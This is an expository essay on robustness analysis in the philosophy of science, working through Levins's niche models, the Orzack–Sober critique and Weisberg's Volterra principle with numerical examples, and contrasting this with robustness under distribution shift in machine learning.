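# Robustness analysis in the philosophy of science and the meanings of robustness in machine learning

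## Two meanings of robustness

Robustness analysis is the practice of checking whether a result survives changes of model, method or assumption, to judge how far to trust it. *Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) describes examples from across the sciences. Ecologists change the parameters in equations for interacting populations, physicists add small disturbances to equations for turbulent flow, and social scientists alter the rules by which people move house in models of segregation. In machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from examples, "robust" usually describes a single trained system that keeps working when conditions change. In both uses, something stays the same while other things vary, but the uses differ in what stays the same and what can be concluded from it.

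Suppose three thermometers in the same bath of warm water all read 50 °C. One uses mercury, one uses alcohol, and one is an electronic probe that senses temperature through the electrical resistance of a wire. A flaw in the mercury tube could make that thermometer read 50 °C by accident, but it would not affect the wire, and three unrelated faults would be unlikely to produce the same number. The agreement is therefore evidence that the water is close to 50 °C. Now suppose there is only one thermometer, and it gives the same reading after someone drops it on a stone floor and puts it back in the bath. This shows that the instrument can withstand a fall, but leaves open whether its reading was correct.

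The three thermometers illustrate the agreement sense of robustness, in which a result is robust when several at least partly independent routes lead to it. For experiments, Jacob Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, calls a hypothesis robust when evidence from multiple techniques with independent background assumptions supports it. Dethier, in *The Unity of Robustness*, likewise treats robustness as a property of a hypothesis relative to a set of lines of evidence. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether "the water is at 50 °C" is robust without specifying across which instruments.

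The dropped thermometer illustrates the stability sense, in which a system is robust when its behaviour varies little under a stated range of changes. For artificial intelligence, NIST, the US standards agency, adopts an international technical standard's definition of robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". A claim of robustness has to state the range, because a thermometer that survives a fall from a table may not survive one from a roof. Somebody also has to decide how much change is acceptable, such as whether a shift of a tenth of a degree counts as damage.

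Either property can occur without the other. Three glass thermometers can give the same reading in the bath and all break when dropped. A thermometer jammed at 20 °C has a completely stable reading, but because it shows 20 after a fall, in an oven and in a freezer, that reading carries no information about temperature. NIST defines accuracy separately, as closeness to the true value, and the jammed thermometer's accuracy varies widely. It is exactly right in a room at 20 °C and thirty degrees off in the bath. Whether the thermometer counts as stable therefore depends on whether one tracks its reading or its error.

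Agreement between different instruments is also harder to get than the example suggests. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Hasok Chang's history of thermometry, compares mercury, alcohol and water thermometers that all read 0 at the freezing point of water and 100 at its boiling point. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one 26. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains that thermometers need not agree between the fixed points because different substances expand differently as they warm.

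In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault applied a more modest test, comparability, which required only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed it at high temperatures. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, one mercury thermometer read 360.5 and another, made with a different glass, read 354. Two air thermometers that Regnault had filled to different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 °C, and he decided to use only air thermometers above 100 °C. The NYU notes suggest that several types of thermometer might each have passed the test and still disagreed with one another, in which case the test would not have settled the true temperature.

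Richard Levins and William Wimsatt largely introduced the agreement sense into the philosophy of science. Levins, a population biologist, recommended in 1966 that modellers study one problem with several models that make different simplifications, and trust the result on which the models converge. Harris notes in *Epistemic value of independent lies* that later writers often quote this passage. Wimsatt, a philosopher, extended the idea to measurement and perception. In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), he also gave the name "illusory robustness" to agreement among ways of reaching a result that only seem independent. Machine learning researchers mostly use the stability sense, which they define differently for different kinds of change. All of this work raises the question of what we are justified in believing when results agree or a system remains stable.

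### Models, hypotheses and degrees of belief

Levins was writing about scientific models. Such a model represents some part or aspect of the world, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* calls its target system. A scale model can represent a bridge, and a pair of equations can represent the rise and fall of predators and their prey. Models usually contain idealizations, which are deliberate simplifications or distortions that make a complicated thing easier to handle. For example, a physicist who models a body sliding across an ice rink may assume that the ice has no friction, although real ice has a little.

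The economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which Houkes and colleagues describe, shows how such assumptions fit together. Schelling placed two groups of equal size at random on a checkerboard. Each individual wants a certain share of its neighbours to belong to its own group, and moves if the share is too low. Even when everyone is content with one third, the board ends up divided into homogeneous neighbourhoods. This result might come from the mild preference or from some detail of the checkerboard. To find out, a modeller can change the size of the board, the size of the population or the rule for moving, and run the model again.

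The core assumption is the one that all the compared models share, here the mild preference for neighbours of one's own group. The board size and the moving rule are auxiliary assumptions, which are simplifications that differ from model to model and that modellers often know to be false. Houkes and colleagues make a related distinction between substantial assumptions, which rest on evidence and identify the causes at work, and tractability assumptions, which make the mathematics manageable. A core assumption is not always substantial. If every version of the model uses a square grid, the grid is part of the core, even though nobody believes that real cities are laid out that way.

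A hypothesis is a claim that may be true or false, such as "mild preferences produce segregation in real cities" or "the water is at 50 °C". People often believe a hypothesis to some degree, called a credence, rather than simply accepting or rejecting it. Bayesian philosophers write credences as numbers between 0 and 1. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a person who is 80% confident of a possibility has a credence of 0.8 in it. When new evidence comes in, the credences of possibilities that conflict with it drop to zero, and the others are scaled up by the same factor so that they total 1.

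How far a piece of evidence should move a credence depends on the likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the hypothesis is false. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability of a hypothesis divided by the probability of its negation:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

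The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) works through an example with American mortality figures. About 2.4 million of the 275 million Americans alive on 1 January 2000 died during that year, so the odds that a randomly chosen one of them died were about 1 to 114. If one learns that this person was at least 75, the odds change. Of those who died, 57% were that old, compared with about 5.6% of those who survived, so the likelihood ratio is 0.57 divided by 0.056, or roughly 10. The odds of death rise to about 1 to 11, a probability of 8.2%.

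The same arithmetic shows why a jammed thermometer's reading is not evidence of the temperature. Take the hypothesis that the bath is within a degree of 50 °C, and suppose a working thermometer would show 50 nine times in ten if this were true and once in ten if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 9, so a reading of 50 turns even odds into odds of 9 to 1. A thermometer jammed at 50 would show 50 in either case, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, relevant evidence has to be capable of "discriminating between the truth and falsity of the hypothesis", which a constant reading cannot do.

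Dethier applies this reasoning to models as well as instruments. A reading from a radar gun can raise the probability that an object travels at about 10 metres per second after falling for one second, and so can a calculation from a model of free fall. The reading doesn't help if the gun is broken, and the calculation doesn't help if the person using the model cannot calculate reliably. Philosophers disagree about whether agreement among idealized models raises credence in the same way as agreement among instruments.

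### Supervised machine learning

The word "model" has another meaning in machine learning, where it refers to a function that takes an input and returns an output, usually with many adjustable numbers inside. In supervised learning, people supply example inputs together with the right answers, called labels. In MNIST, a well-known collection of such examples, each input is a small greyscale image of a handwritten digit, and its label is a number from zero to nine. A training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match most of the labels in the training data. The finished model is meant to give right answers, and nobody has to suppose that it represents how people write.

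A model could do well on its training data by memorizing them, so researchers keep a second set of examples back as test data. Moritz Hardt, in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, regards this split as the simple trick on which the whole field turns: model builders may do as they like with the training set, and the test set decides the ranking. The share of test examples that a model gets wrong is its error rate. On MNIST, according to Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy, an error rate of 0.13%. More generally, for a model f and n test examples, each with an input x and a label y,

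empirical error = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

where ℓ is the penalty for an answer. With a penalty of 1 for each mistake and 0 for each right answer, the empirical error is just the error rate.

Researchers use the test images mainly to estimate the expected error, which is the average penalty over all the inputs that might come from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which the empirical error is a reasonable estimate of it. First, the test data must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. Second, the test examples must be independent draws from a single distribution, meaning that the probability of each combination of input and label stays fixed. Ten thousand digits written by one clerk, for example, would be a poor sample of a nation's handwriting. Third, there must be enough examples, because in a test of twenty images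 one mistake changes the error rate by five percentage points. Researchers commonly split one collection at random into training and test data, and then assume that both samples come from one distribution.

The first condition may not hold for large language models. Companies train them on large collections of internet text. In the essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt points out that evaluators neither know nor control what those collections contain. A weaker model may outrank a better one because its training data happened to include material closer to the test. Hardt proposes giving every model the same additional training on the task before comparing them.

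Once a model is deployed, or put to use on real tasks, its inputs may differ from anything in the original collection. For example, a digit reader trained on clean scans may be given phone photographs taken in poor light. Such a difference between the training data and the data in use is called a distribution shift. After a shift, the test error no longer reliably estimates the error in use, however large the test set was. A model is robust in the stability sense if its error rate stays low through the shift, and an ordinary test score cannot show whether it will.

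Hardt reports for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that accuracy figures do not carry over from one dataset to another, even when the datasets are similar, but that model rankings carry over surprisingly well. Researchers built ImageNot from noisy web data, matching the standard image collection ImageNet in size but making it as different as they could in every other way. When they trained the main image-recognition designs of the ImageNet era on ImageNot from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Whether this counts as robustness depends on whether one needs the ranking or the error rate to stay the same.

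## How Levins drew conclusions from several false models

Levins's advice to compare several models came out of a practical difficulty in biology. Population geneticists tracked gene frequencies within one species and usually assumed a constant environment. Population ecologists let the environment vary and studied several species at once, but treated each species as genetically uniform. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) pointed to growing evidence that evolution and changes in population size can happen at similar speeds, so biologists needed to model both together.

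A model that included all this complexity would need perhaps 100 simultaneous partial differential equations, which relate the rates at which many quantities change. Biologists would have to measure hundreds of parameters, many of which would take a lifetime each. Nobody could solve the equations on paper, and they exceeded the capacity of even good computers. Any solution would be a complicated expression of fractions and products that biologists could not interpret.

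Faster computers have since made such equations easier to solve, but not easier to understand. Hasnes-Beninson (2024), in *A strategy to what end?*, quotes a draft from Levins's archive, according to which computers can handle highly complex problems but the numbers usually don't explain why a system behaves as it does. On Hasnes-Beninson's reading, intelligibility was the one requirement on a model that Levins would not give up.

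Biologists therefore had to simplify, and Levins saw them giving up generality, realism or precision. Many fishery biologists gave up generality. They measured a few relevant quantities accurately and made precise predictions for one situation. Physicists who moved into biology mostly gave up realism. They wrote general equations for predators and prey, left out time lags and crowding, and hoped the errors would cancel. Levins and the ecologist Robert MacArthur gave up precision. They specified only whether a curve rises or falls, or which way it bends, so they could predict only comparisons, for instance between tropical and temperate species.

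Vague assumptions are harder to get wrong, but Levins conceded that even his most flexible models had artificial parts. He contrasted such models with maps. Everyone knows that distances on a map correspond to distances on the ground, that the colours are arbitrary, and that a microscope would show only the fibres of the paper. With a mathematical model in biology, it is not always obvious which results reflect nature and which come from the model's artificial parts.

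This doubt led Levins to compare several models. The models should share a biological assumption, and he called a result that holds despite their different simplifications a robust theorem. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies".

### Three models of niche breadth

Levins's main example is the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches and tend toward polymorphism. A species has a broad niche if it does well across a wide range of conditions, and it is polymorphic if two or more distinct inherited types live side by side. Here, an environment is uncertain when conditions change between generations, or when each individual spends its life in one habitat but could have landed in another. Levins contrasted this with fine-grained variety, in which every individual passes through many small patches of each habitat.

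The fitness-set model has two habitats and plots each type of organism as a point whose coordinates are its fitness (reproductive success) in each habitat. The curve of fitness against environment has the same shape for every type but peaks in a different place. An intermediate type does well in both habitats if they are fairly similar. If they are very different, it does badly in both, and a mixed population of two specialists can outperform it.

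Which population does best also depends on how the habitats combine. If habitat 1 makes up a share q of the environment, and W₁ and W₂ are the fitnesses in the two habitats, then the rate of increase is

fine-grained variety: qW₁ + (1 − q)W₂

change between generations: W₁^q × W₂^(1−q)

The second formula is a product because population growth multiplies over time. A population that grows tenfold and then shrinks to a tenth of its new size returns to its original size.

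Some invented numbers illustrate the effect. Suppose conditions are wet 70% of the time and dry 30%. A wet specialist leaves 10 offspring in wet conditions and 1 in dry, a dry specialist does the reverse, and an intermediate type leaves 4 in either. If every individual moves through both habitats, the wet specialist averages 7.3 offspring, against 5.5 for an even mix of the two specialists and 4 for the intermediate type. If each generation is instead entirely wet or entirely dry, the wet specialist's long-run growth falls to 10^0.7 × 1^0.3, or about 5.0 per generation, which is less than the 5.5 the even mix still gets in every generation. This calculation assumes that the population returns to an even mix each time, although nothing in the model would make it do so.

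The fixed-area model drops the assumption that all fitness curves have the same shape and fixes only the total area C under the curve, which a population can distribute over a continuous range of environments. With fine-grained variety, the population does best by putting all of C into the most common environment. With change over time, the best fitness in each environment s is C × P(s), where P(s) is how often that environment occurs. For example, if C is 10 and there are two seasons, wet 70% of the time and dry 30%, the best split is 7 for wet and 3 for dry, which gives growth by a factor of about 5.4 per generation. Putting all 10 into wet conditions would wipe the population out in the first dry generation. The more variable the environment, the flatter the best curve and the broader the niche. Polymorphism follows only if the environment varies more widely than any single type can tolerate.

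The two models differ in their assumptions about fitness as well as in the shape of the curve. In the fitness-set model, a type that suits wet conditions may also have some success in dry ones, whereas in the fixed-area model, fitness in one environment contributes nothing to survival in another. Levins took their agreement as support for the theorem, but noted that both identify the best possible population and leave out inheritance. He had claimed only that populations would differ in the direction of their optima, not that evolution would reach those optima, and he admitted that even this weaker claim was not obvious.

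The one-gene model adds inheritance. A single gene has two variants, A₁ and A₂, which give three genotypes: A₁A₁, A₁A₂ and A₂A₂. The rules of inheritance limit which mixtures can occur. For example, a population cannot remain half A₁A₁ and half A₂A₂, because matings between the two produce A₁A₂ offspring. Levins relied on the geneticist Ronald Fisher's result that, under fairly general conditions, selection moves gene frequencies toward the highest average log fitness. This is equivalent to maximizing the weighted average when variety is fine-grained, and the product when the environment is uncertain.

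| | Fitness set | Fixed area | One gene |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Environments | Two habitats | A continuous range | Two habitats |
| Limit on fitness | Same curve for every type, different peaks | Same total area under the curve | Three genotypes and the rules of inheritance |
| Fine-grained variety favours | Specialists, if the habitats differ greatly | Specialists in the most common environment | Specialists, unless A₁A₂ is better on average |
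| Uncertainty favours | A mix of specialists, if the habitats differ greatly | A broad fitness curve | A mix of genotypes, if the habitats differ enough |

The one-gene model supports the theorem less cleanly than the other two. Polymorphism can arise without any uncertainty if A₁A₂ does better on average than the other genotypes. In the uncertain environment Levins drew, selection favours two gene frequencies, one specialized and one polymorphic, so uncertainty makes a broad niche possible but does not guarantee it. Levins also cited work on habitat selection, productivity and ways of getting food, which he said converged on the same theorem.

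He did not say which "common biological assumption" the three models share, but the formulas suggest an answer. In each, fitness averages out when individuals sample many patches and multiplies when conditions are uncertain. The multiplication has the largest effect on the result, because one very bad generation can cancel many good ones. The models also need some trade-off between environments, since a type that was best everywhere would take over. Both assumptions are plausible for many species. But the models also share a weakness, because none of them includes a competing species. If a competitor already held the dry habitat, a broader niche might not be an advantage.

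### A result that a predator reverses

For contrast, Levins gave an example of a theorem that is not robust: that a high intrinsic rate of increase leads to a smaller average population. The intrinsic rate, r, is how fast a population grows when it is small and has plenty of room. The claim can come from the logistic equation, a standard model of growth under crowding:

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

Here x is the population size, dx/dt is its rate of change, and K is the carrying capacity, the number of individuals the environment can support. If K is constant, the population settles at K whatever the value of r, so r could affect the average population size only if something kept pushing the population away from K.

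The biologist Egbert Leigh had shown in 1965 that the result also holds in a system of many predator and prey species with no carrying capacity. Although the two quite different models agreed, Levins distrusted the result because he thought both derivations had the same explanation. In the logistic equation, r multiplies the whole right-hand side, so a high r speeds up both growth when the population is below K and the crash when it is above. Nobody had intended the faster crash when defining r, and whether it happens in nature depends on how a species uses its resources.

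Even within the logistic model, a small addition can reverse the result. Suppose that outside predators remove a fixed proportion p of the population per unit of time:

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K − px

The population stops changing when growth equals loss, which happens at x = K(1 − p/r) as long as r is larger than p. With K = 100 and p = 0.2, a population with r = 0.5 settles at 100 × (1 − 0.4) = 60. If r rises to 1, it settles at 100 × (1 − 0.2) = 80. Faster growth now means a larger population, because the animals replace their losses more quickly. Levins concluded that the original theorem was interesting but fragile, and that it might reflect details of the model rather than real populations.

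The example also shows how his method can mislead. Someone who compared only the logistic equation with Leigh's system would have found that two models with very different structures agreed, and might have wrongly concluded that the result was robust. Levins avoided this mistake by asking why the models agreed and then trying a variant in which the result might fail.

### Orzack and Sober's three cases

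In 1993 the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober published a critical assessment of Levins's paper. They took a robust theorem to be a statement R that logically follows from every model in a set, and asked when this gives us reason to believe R. Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, summarizes their answer in three cases:

- We know that one of the models is true. Then R is true, even if we don't know which model it is. If a fish breeds either once or twice a year, and its numbers recover on both assumptions, they will recover.
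- We know that all of the models are false. Then their agreement does not make R true, because false assumptions can imply false conclusions as easily as true ones.
- We don't know whether any of the models is true. Then their agreement does not prove R.

The second case is the problem for Levins, because he had offered his method for models that everyone knows to be false. Weisberg (2005), in a paper also called *Robustness Analysis*, develops the objection that the method fails for idealized models, the ones it is supposed to help with, and then answers it. Orzack and Sober also suspected Levins of offering a kind of confirmation that needed no observations, because he wrote that the fragile theorem "cannot be asserted as a biological fact", which seemed to imply that a robust one could be.

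The objection is logically correct. The third case does leave some room for degrees of belief, because R must be at least as probable as the claim that one of the models is true. Suppose that at most one of three models can be true, and that our credences in them are 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. If each model implies R, our credence in R should be at least the sum, 0.45. But this doesn't help with idealized models. If every model contains an assumption that we know to be false, our credence in each is zero, so the lower limit on our credence in R is also zero.

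### Levins's reply

Levins answered that Orzack and Sober had treated each model as a single unit, true or false as a whole. He divided it into a core C, which the modeller either trusts or wants to test, and a variable part V, which is there for convenience or because it holds in some cases. The argument then runs:

C and V₁ together imply R

C and V₂ together imply R, and so on for every variant

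so C, together with "V₁ or V₂ or …", implies R

If the variants exhaust the admissible alternatives, then "V₁ or V₂ or …" is bound to be true, and C implies R by itself.

The logistic equation is a small example. Let C be logistic growth with a constant K, let the variants be different rates p of loss to predators, and let R be the claim that the population never settles above K. If p is zero, the population settles at K. If p is above zero but below the growth rate r, it settles at K(1 − p/r), which is less than K. If p is at least r, it dies out. These cases cover every possible loss rate, so R follows whatever the rate is.

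This argument is valid, but it does not justify conclusions drawn from a set of models that are all false. If the variants exhaust the alternatives, one of them must be true. If the core is also true, then the model that combines them is true, and Orzack and Sober had already accepted the inference for that case. The division into core and variants still shows how a biologist could know that one of the models is true without knowing which. For example, a fisheries scientist who had never measured p could rely on the result about K.

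### When the variants run out

Modellers can rarely list every alternative. The predator example covers all rates of loss but not other influences on a population, such as immigration. With K = 100, r = 0.5, no predators and five animals arriving from elsewhere per unit of time, the population settles at about 109, above the supposed ceiling. In the niche example, the fitness-set model treats fitness curves as identical apart from the position of the peak. Levins acknowledged that real curves also differ in height and in how steeply they fall, so the true curves were not among the ones he tried.

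Levins claimed less for such cases. He wrote that the more inclusive the set of variants, the more confidence we can have that C implies R, and that if the variants span a wide enough range, we may say that C *usually* implies R. He thought this unexciting as mathematics but possibly good biology. The inference is now a generalization from a sample rather than a proof. The result followed from the core with every variant that someone tried, so it probably follows with the real one too.

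The strength of that inference depends on the sample of models. Modellers choose variants partly because they can solve them, and solvable equations may resemble one another in ways that natural systems do not. Levins advised making the variable parts differ as widely as possible, which helps, but models can look very different and still share the feature responsible for a result, as the logistic equation and Leigh's system do. Saying that a result "usually" holds also requires specifying a range of cases, because a result that holds in nine out of ten solvable models may not hold in nine out of ten lakes.

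A different problem is that comparing models cannot show whether the result depends on simplifications they all share. These simplifications belong to the core, like a square grid in every version of Schelling's model. The three niche models, for example, all leave out competitors. Comparing them therefore supports the claim that uncertainty favours broad niches when growth multiplies over generations, types face trade-offs and competitors don't interfere. More models without competitors would not remove the last condition.

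Weisberg later wrote robust theorems as conditionals, which state that the result follows from the core, other things being equal. Plutynski's *Strategies of Model Building in Population Genetics* defends robustness analysis as a tool for something close to confirmation. Lehtinen's *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* responds to a 2025 challenge by Orzack, Sober and Brian McLoone.

### Who vouches for the core

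Even a complete proof that the core C implies the result R does not show that C is true. If a biologist has a credence of 0.6 in C, the proof justifies a credence of at least 0.6 in R. If C leads to R in only 90% of the situations where C holds, that minimum falls to 0.54. Testing more variants can bring the minimum closer to 0.6, but it cannot raise the biologist's credence in C.

Levins was accused of wanting confirmation without observation. He replied that biologists rely on observation when they choose the core, decide which variants are plausible, and test the predictions. He claimed strong support for a conclusion only if we are also confident that the core, the part shared by all the models, is true. This answers the charge, but it gives the comparison of models a smaller role than the slogan about truth and lies suggests.

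Comparing models can still make observations more informative. When a prediction from a single model fails, the model's defenders can blame a simplification and keep the core. If the prediction follows from every plausible variant with the same core, blaming a simplification is much less convincing, and the failure counts against the core. Levins had this use in mind when he wrote that the problem was to find what the true part of a model implies, "either for prediction or testing".

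Testing the niche theorem requires a way to measure niche breadth, and Levins offered two. Both are calculated from the proportion of a species found in each sample, and both are higher when the proportions are more even. Levins applied them to fruit flies from 21 collections in Puerto Rico. *Drosophila melanogaster* had a broader seasonal niche than a species labelled X6 on one measure (14.4 versus 13.9) but a narrower one on the other (10.5 versus 12.0). Levins regarded neither measure as the true one and recommended that ecologists report both.

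## Whether agreement among models is evidence about the world

Levins ended up defending a conditional claim: if the core shared by the models is true, the result usually follows. The philosopher Michael Weisberg made finding such conditionals the aim of robustness analysis. Weisberg describes four steps, some of which a modeller can carry out at the same time:

1. Collect a varied group of models of one phenomenon and look for a prediction they share.
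2. Find the structure common to the models that produces this prediction.
3. Interpret the mathematics empirically, by deciding what each part of the structure stands for in the world.
4. Vary the situation further to find out what breaks the link between the structure and the prediction.

Once modellers have interpreted the mathematics, they can state the robust theorem as a claim about causes. By varying the model further, they may be able to replace the vague phrase "other things being equal" with a list of the conditions under which the theorem would fail.

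### The Volterra principle

Weisberg's example comes from the study of predators and their prey. Predatory fish became more abundant in the Adriatic during the First World War, when people fished less. The mathematician Vito Volterra explained the change with a model that Alfred Lotka analysed independently:

x′ = ax − bxy

y′ = −cy + dxy

Here x is the number of prey, y is the number of predators, and x′ and y′ are their rates of change. Prey multiply at rate a when left alone, and predators die at rate c when they have no food. How fast predators catch prey depends on b, and how fast the catch turns into new predators depends on d.

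Both populations stop changing when x = c/d and y = a/b. With the invented values a = 1, b = 0.1, c = 0.5 and d = 0.02, this happens at 25 prey and 10 predators. The populations usually cycle around these values forever instead of settling there, but their averages over a full cycle are still 25 and 10. The growth rate per head of prey is a − by. This rate must average zero over a cycle because the prey population ends where it began, so the average of y is a/b. The same reasoning applied to the predators gives the average number of prey.

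Now suppose someone applies a biocide, a poison that kills both species, at a rate of 0.2. The growth rate of the prey falls from 1 to 0.8, and the death rate of the predators rises from 0.5 to 0.7. The averages become 0.7/0.02 = 35 prey and 0.8/0.1 = 8 predators, so poisoning both species raises the average number of prey. Predators that die faster need more food to replace their losses, so their numbers hold steady only when prey are more plentiful. If spraying starts when there are 25 prey and 10 predators, both populations decline at first, and the prey increase only later.

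A general biocide therefore increases the prey and decreases the predators, which is called the Volterra principle. Fishing acts like a biocide, so stopping it has the opposite effect. In the calculation, the average number of predators rises from 8 to 10 when fishing stops, and the average number of prey drops from 35 to 25. The same kind of change was seen in the Adriatic.

One obvious fault of the basic model is that its prey would multiply without limit if there were no predators. Adding a carrying capacity K changes the first equation to x′ = ax(1 − x/K) − bxy. If K is 100, the endless cycles disappear and the populations settle at 25 prey and 7.5 predators. A biocide of strength 0.2 again raises the prey to 35, while the predators fall to 4.5. Unlike the cycles, then, the biocide's effect was not an artefact of leaving out crowding.

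In these figures, the biocide is a separate source of deaths. Weisberg represents it as a lower growth rate for the prey, which in the crowded model also weakens the effect of crowding. Levins had objected to this double role of the growth rate in the logistic equation. It makes little difference here, since the predators fall to 5.2 in Weisberg's version instead of 4.5.

Weisberg then adds satiation. In the basic model, a predator surrounded by 25 prey catches 2.5 per unit of time, and one surrounded by 1,000 catches 100. A more realistic predator gets full, so its catch levels off at a maximum. If the maximum is 5 and the other numbers stay the same, the biocide raises the prey from about 35 to 60 and lowers the predators from about 9.1 to 3.4. With other values, satiation can bring back lasting cycles, and Weisberg reports that the biocide still increases the relative number of prey.

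That last result is weaker than the principle itself. Weisberg's algebra tracks the ratio of predators to prey, which can fall even if both numbers rise. In the examples above, prey increase and predators decrease, but the ratio alone does not establish this.

### Where the principle fails

Even in the crowded model, more biocide means more prey only up to a certain dose. The predators dwindle as the biocide gets stronger, and at a strength of 0.5 they die out. Beyond that, there are no predators left to remove, so more biocide only reduces the prey. Above a strength of 0.75, fewer than 25 prey remain, so the biocide has reduced their number overall, as a farmer might naively have expected.

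Crowding among the predators can reverse the principle even at a low dose. Suppose that predators fight over territory, so that each has an extra death rate of m times the number of predators. Adding this to the basic model gives

y′ = −cy + dxy − my²

If m is 0.05, the biocide raises the number of prey from 50 to 55. If m is 0.2, it lowers the number from 125 to 115, because it reduces the predators' total death rate. That rate starts at 0.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.5. The biocide adds 0.2, but it also leaves only 8 predators, who fight less, so the rate drops to 0.7 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.3. The predators then need less food to hold their numbers steady. The biocide lowers the number of prey whenever m is larger than b.

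| Model | Prey, before and after | Predators, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 25 → 35 | 10 → 8 |
| Prey crowding | 25 → 35 | 7.5 → 4.5 |
| Prey crowding and satiation | 35 → 60 | 9.1 → 3.4 |
| Weak predator crowding | 50 → 55 | 10 → 8 |
| Strong predator crowding | 125 → 115 | 10 → 8 |

Whether the last row refutes the robust theorem depends on how one describes the core. Lehtinen describes it as negative coupling, in which more predators slow prey growth and more prey speed up predator growth. The model with strong predator crowding has this coupling, so the phrase "other things being equal" has to exclude this model. Weisberg, following the ecologist Joan Roughgarden, also requires that the growth rate of the prey mostly control the number of predators and that the death rate of the predators mostly control the number of prey. Strong predator crowding breaks the second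 condition, so the theorem doesn't apply.

The more demanding version is safer but harder to use. A biologist can see that pike eat perch, but may need years of measurements to find out what mostly controls the number of perch in a lake. With those measurements, the biologist might hardly need the theorem.

### Changing numbers, structure and representation

Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman (2008), in *The Robust Volterra Principle*, distinguish three kinds of change under which a result may still hold. A result has parameter robustness if it still holds when the numbers in a model change. In the basic model, the Volterra principle holds for any positive values of a, b, c and d, as long as the biocide kills prey at a rate below their growth rate. The biocide need not kill both species at the same rate, but if it killed only prey, the average number of prey would stay at 25 and the predators would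 decline.

A result is structurally robust if it survives changes to the model's mechanisms, such as adding crowding or satiation, and representationally robust if it survives a change in the kind of description. Weisberg and Reisman replaced the equations with two individual-based models, which are computer simulations that track each animal separately, and the principle still held. This matters because the equations assume that population sizes vary smoothly, while real populations change by whole animals.

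Wybo Houkes and Krist Vaesen (2012), in *Robust! Handle with Care*, object that these kinds of robustness differ in form and in what they are good for. The predator example supports them. Trying a thousand values of a, b, c and d in the basic model would never show that fights between predators can reverse the result, because the basic model contains no fights. Varying the numbers helps someone who is unsure of the measurements but does little for someone who doubts the equations.

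*Robust, Causal, and Incremental Approaches to Investigating Linguistic Adaptation* extends the idea beyond models, using "methodological robustness" to mean agreement among models, laboratory experiments and studies of recorded language. For example, in both computer simulations and laboratory experiments with people, languages come to build complex meanings out of reusable parts when they pass from learner to learner and have to be both compact and expressive. The simulations have transparent mechanisms but may represent human thinking poorly, while the experiments use real human brains, whose mechanisms are hidden. Agreement between the two is worth more than agreement between two simulations, because one of the methods includes observations of the thing being studied.

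### What the comparison confirms

Weisberg is often counted among the defenders of robustness analysis, but he assigns it a limited role: "Robustness analysis helps to identify robust theorems, but it does not confirm them." Support for the theorems comes from what he calls low-level confirmation, which is evidence that a type of mathematics can represent a type of phenomenon. For example, a biologist who has watched a population grow logistically for 20 generations takes a risk in predicting that it will continue to do so. It is much safer to claim that *if* it continues, the logistic equation will predict its size, because past successes with the equation support that claim. Weisberg holds that ecologists' experience with coupled equations similarly entitles them to read a mathematical dependence as a causal one.

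This explains how a robust theorem can be about animals as well as equations, but not why it should hold in a lake that differs from every model. Past success with coupled equations supports the claim that a lake with exactly the modelled structure will behave as the model does. Real lakes also have parasites, seasons and anglers. The reason to expect the principle to hold despite these complications is that it has held when modellers added others, so comparing models seems to do more than identify a hypothesis.

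Using the theorem to predict also requires evidence that the real system has the core structure. Weisberg suggests that if a sufficiently varied set of models all contain the structure, the real system very likely has it too. This is the least convincing part of his account. Ecologists put predation into every predator-prey model because they set out to model predation, so its presence in all the models is not evidence that predators control the prey in a particular lake.

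Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, give the comparison a larger role. In economics, the substantial assumptions typically describe how people behave. If a result survives when economists swap one false tractability assumption for another, they have less reason to fear that it depends on those falsehoods. The three conclude that this should make us more confident in the robust theorem that links the substantial assumptions to the result. The intuition is that it would be a remarkable coincidence if several unrelated falsehoods all produced the same conclusion.

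Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova (2011) reply in *Buyer Beware* that robustness analysis is a method of discovery, not of confirmation. Modellers can usually replace only some of their idealizations, and the result might depend on the rest. For example, the predator models in the first three rows of the table differ in their assumptions about prey crowding and predator appetite, and all give the same result. But all three also assume that predators don't interfere with one another, and strong enough interference reverses the result.

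Fuller (2025), in *Tractability assumptions and derivational robustness, a match made in heaven?*, adds that tractability assumptions raise different concerns, so varying the assumptions cannot settle them all. For instance, treating animals as a continuous quantity may introduce a small error that shrinks as the population grows, and a modeller can test for this by simulating individual animals. Leaving out territorial fights omits a cause, which the modeller has to think of before they can test its effect.

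Some philosophers answer the charge that false models cannot support anything by no longer asking whether models are true. *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope* (2024), a study of the first image of a black hole, notes that most philosophers see value in varying experimental conditions, but fewer see value in varying models. It connects this difference to the idea that models must be true to be informative. If scientists instead judge models as tools, by their adequacy for a purpose, then varying models is much like varying instruments. For example, the basic predator model is bad at predicting cycles but may be good for predicting whether a biocide raises or lowers average populations.

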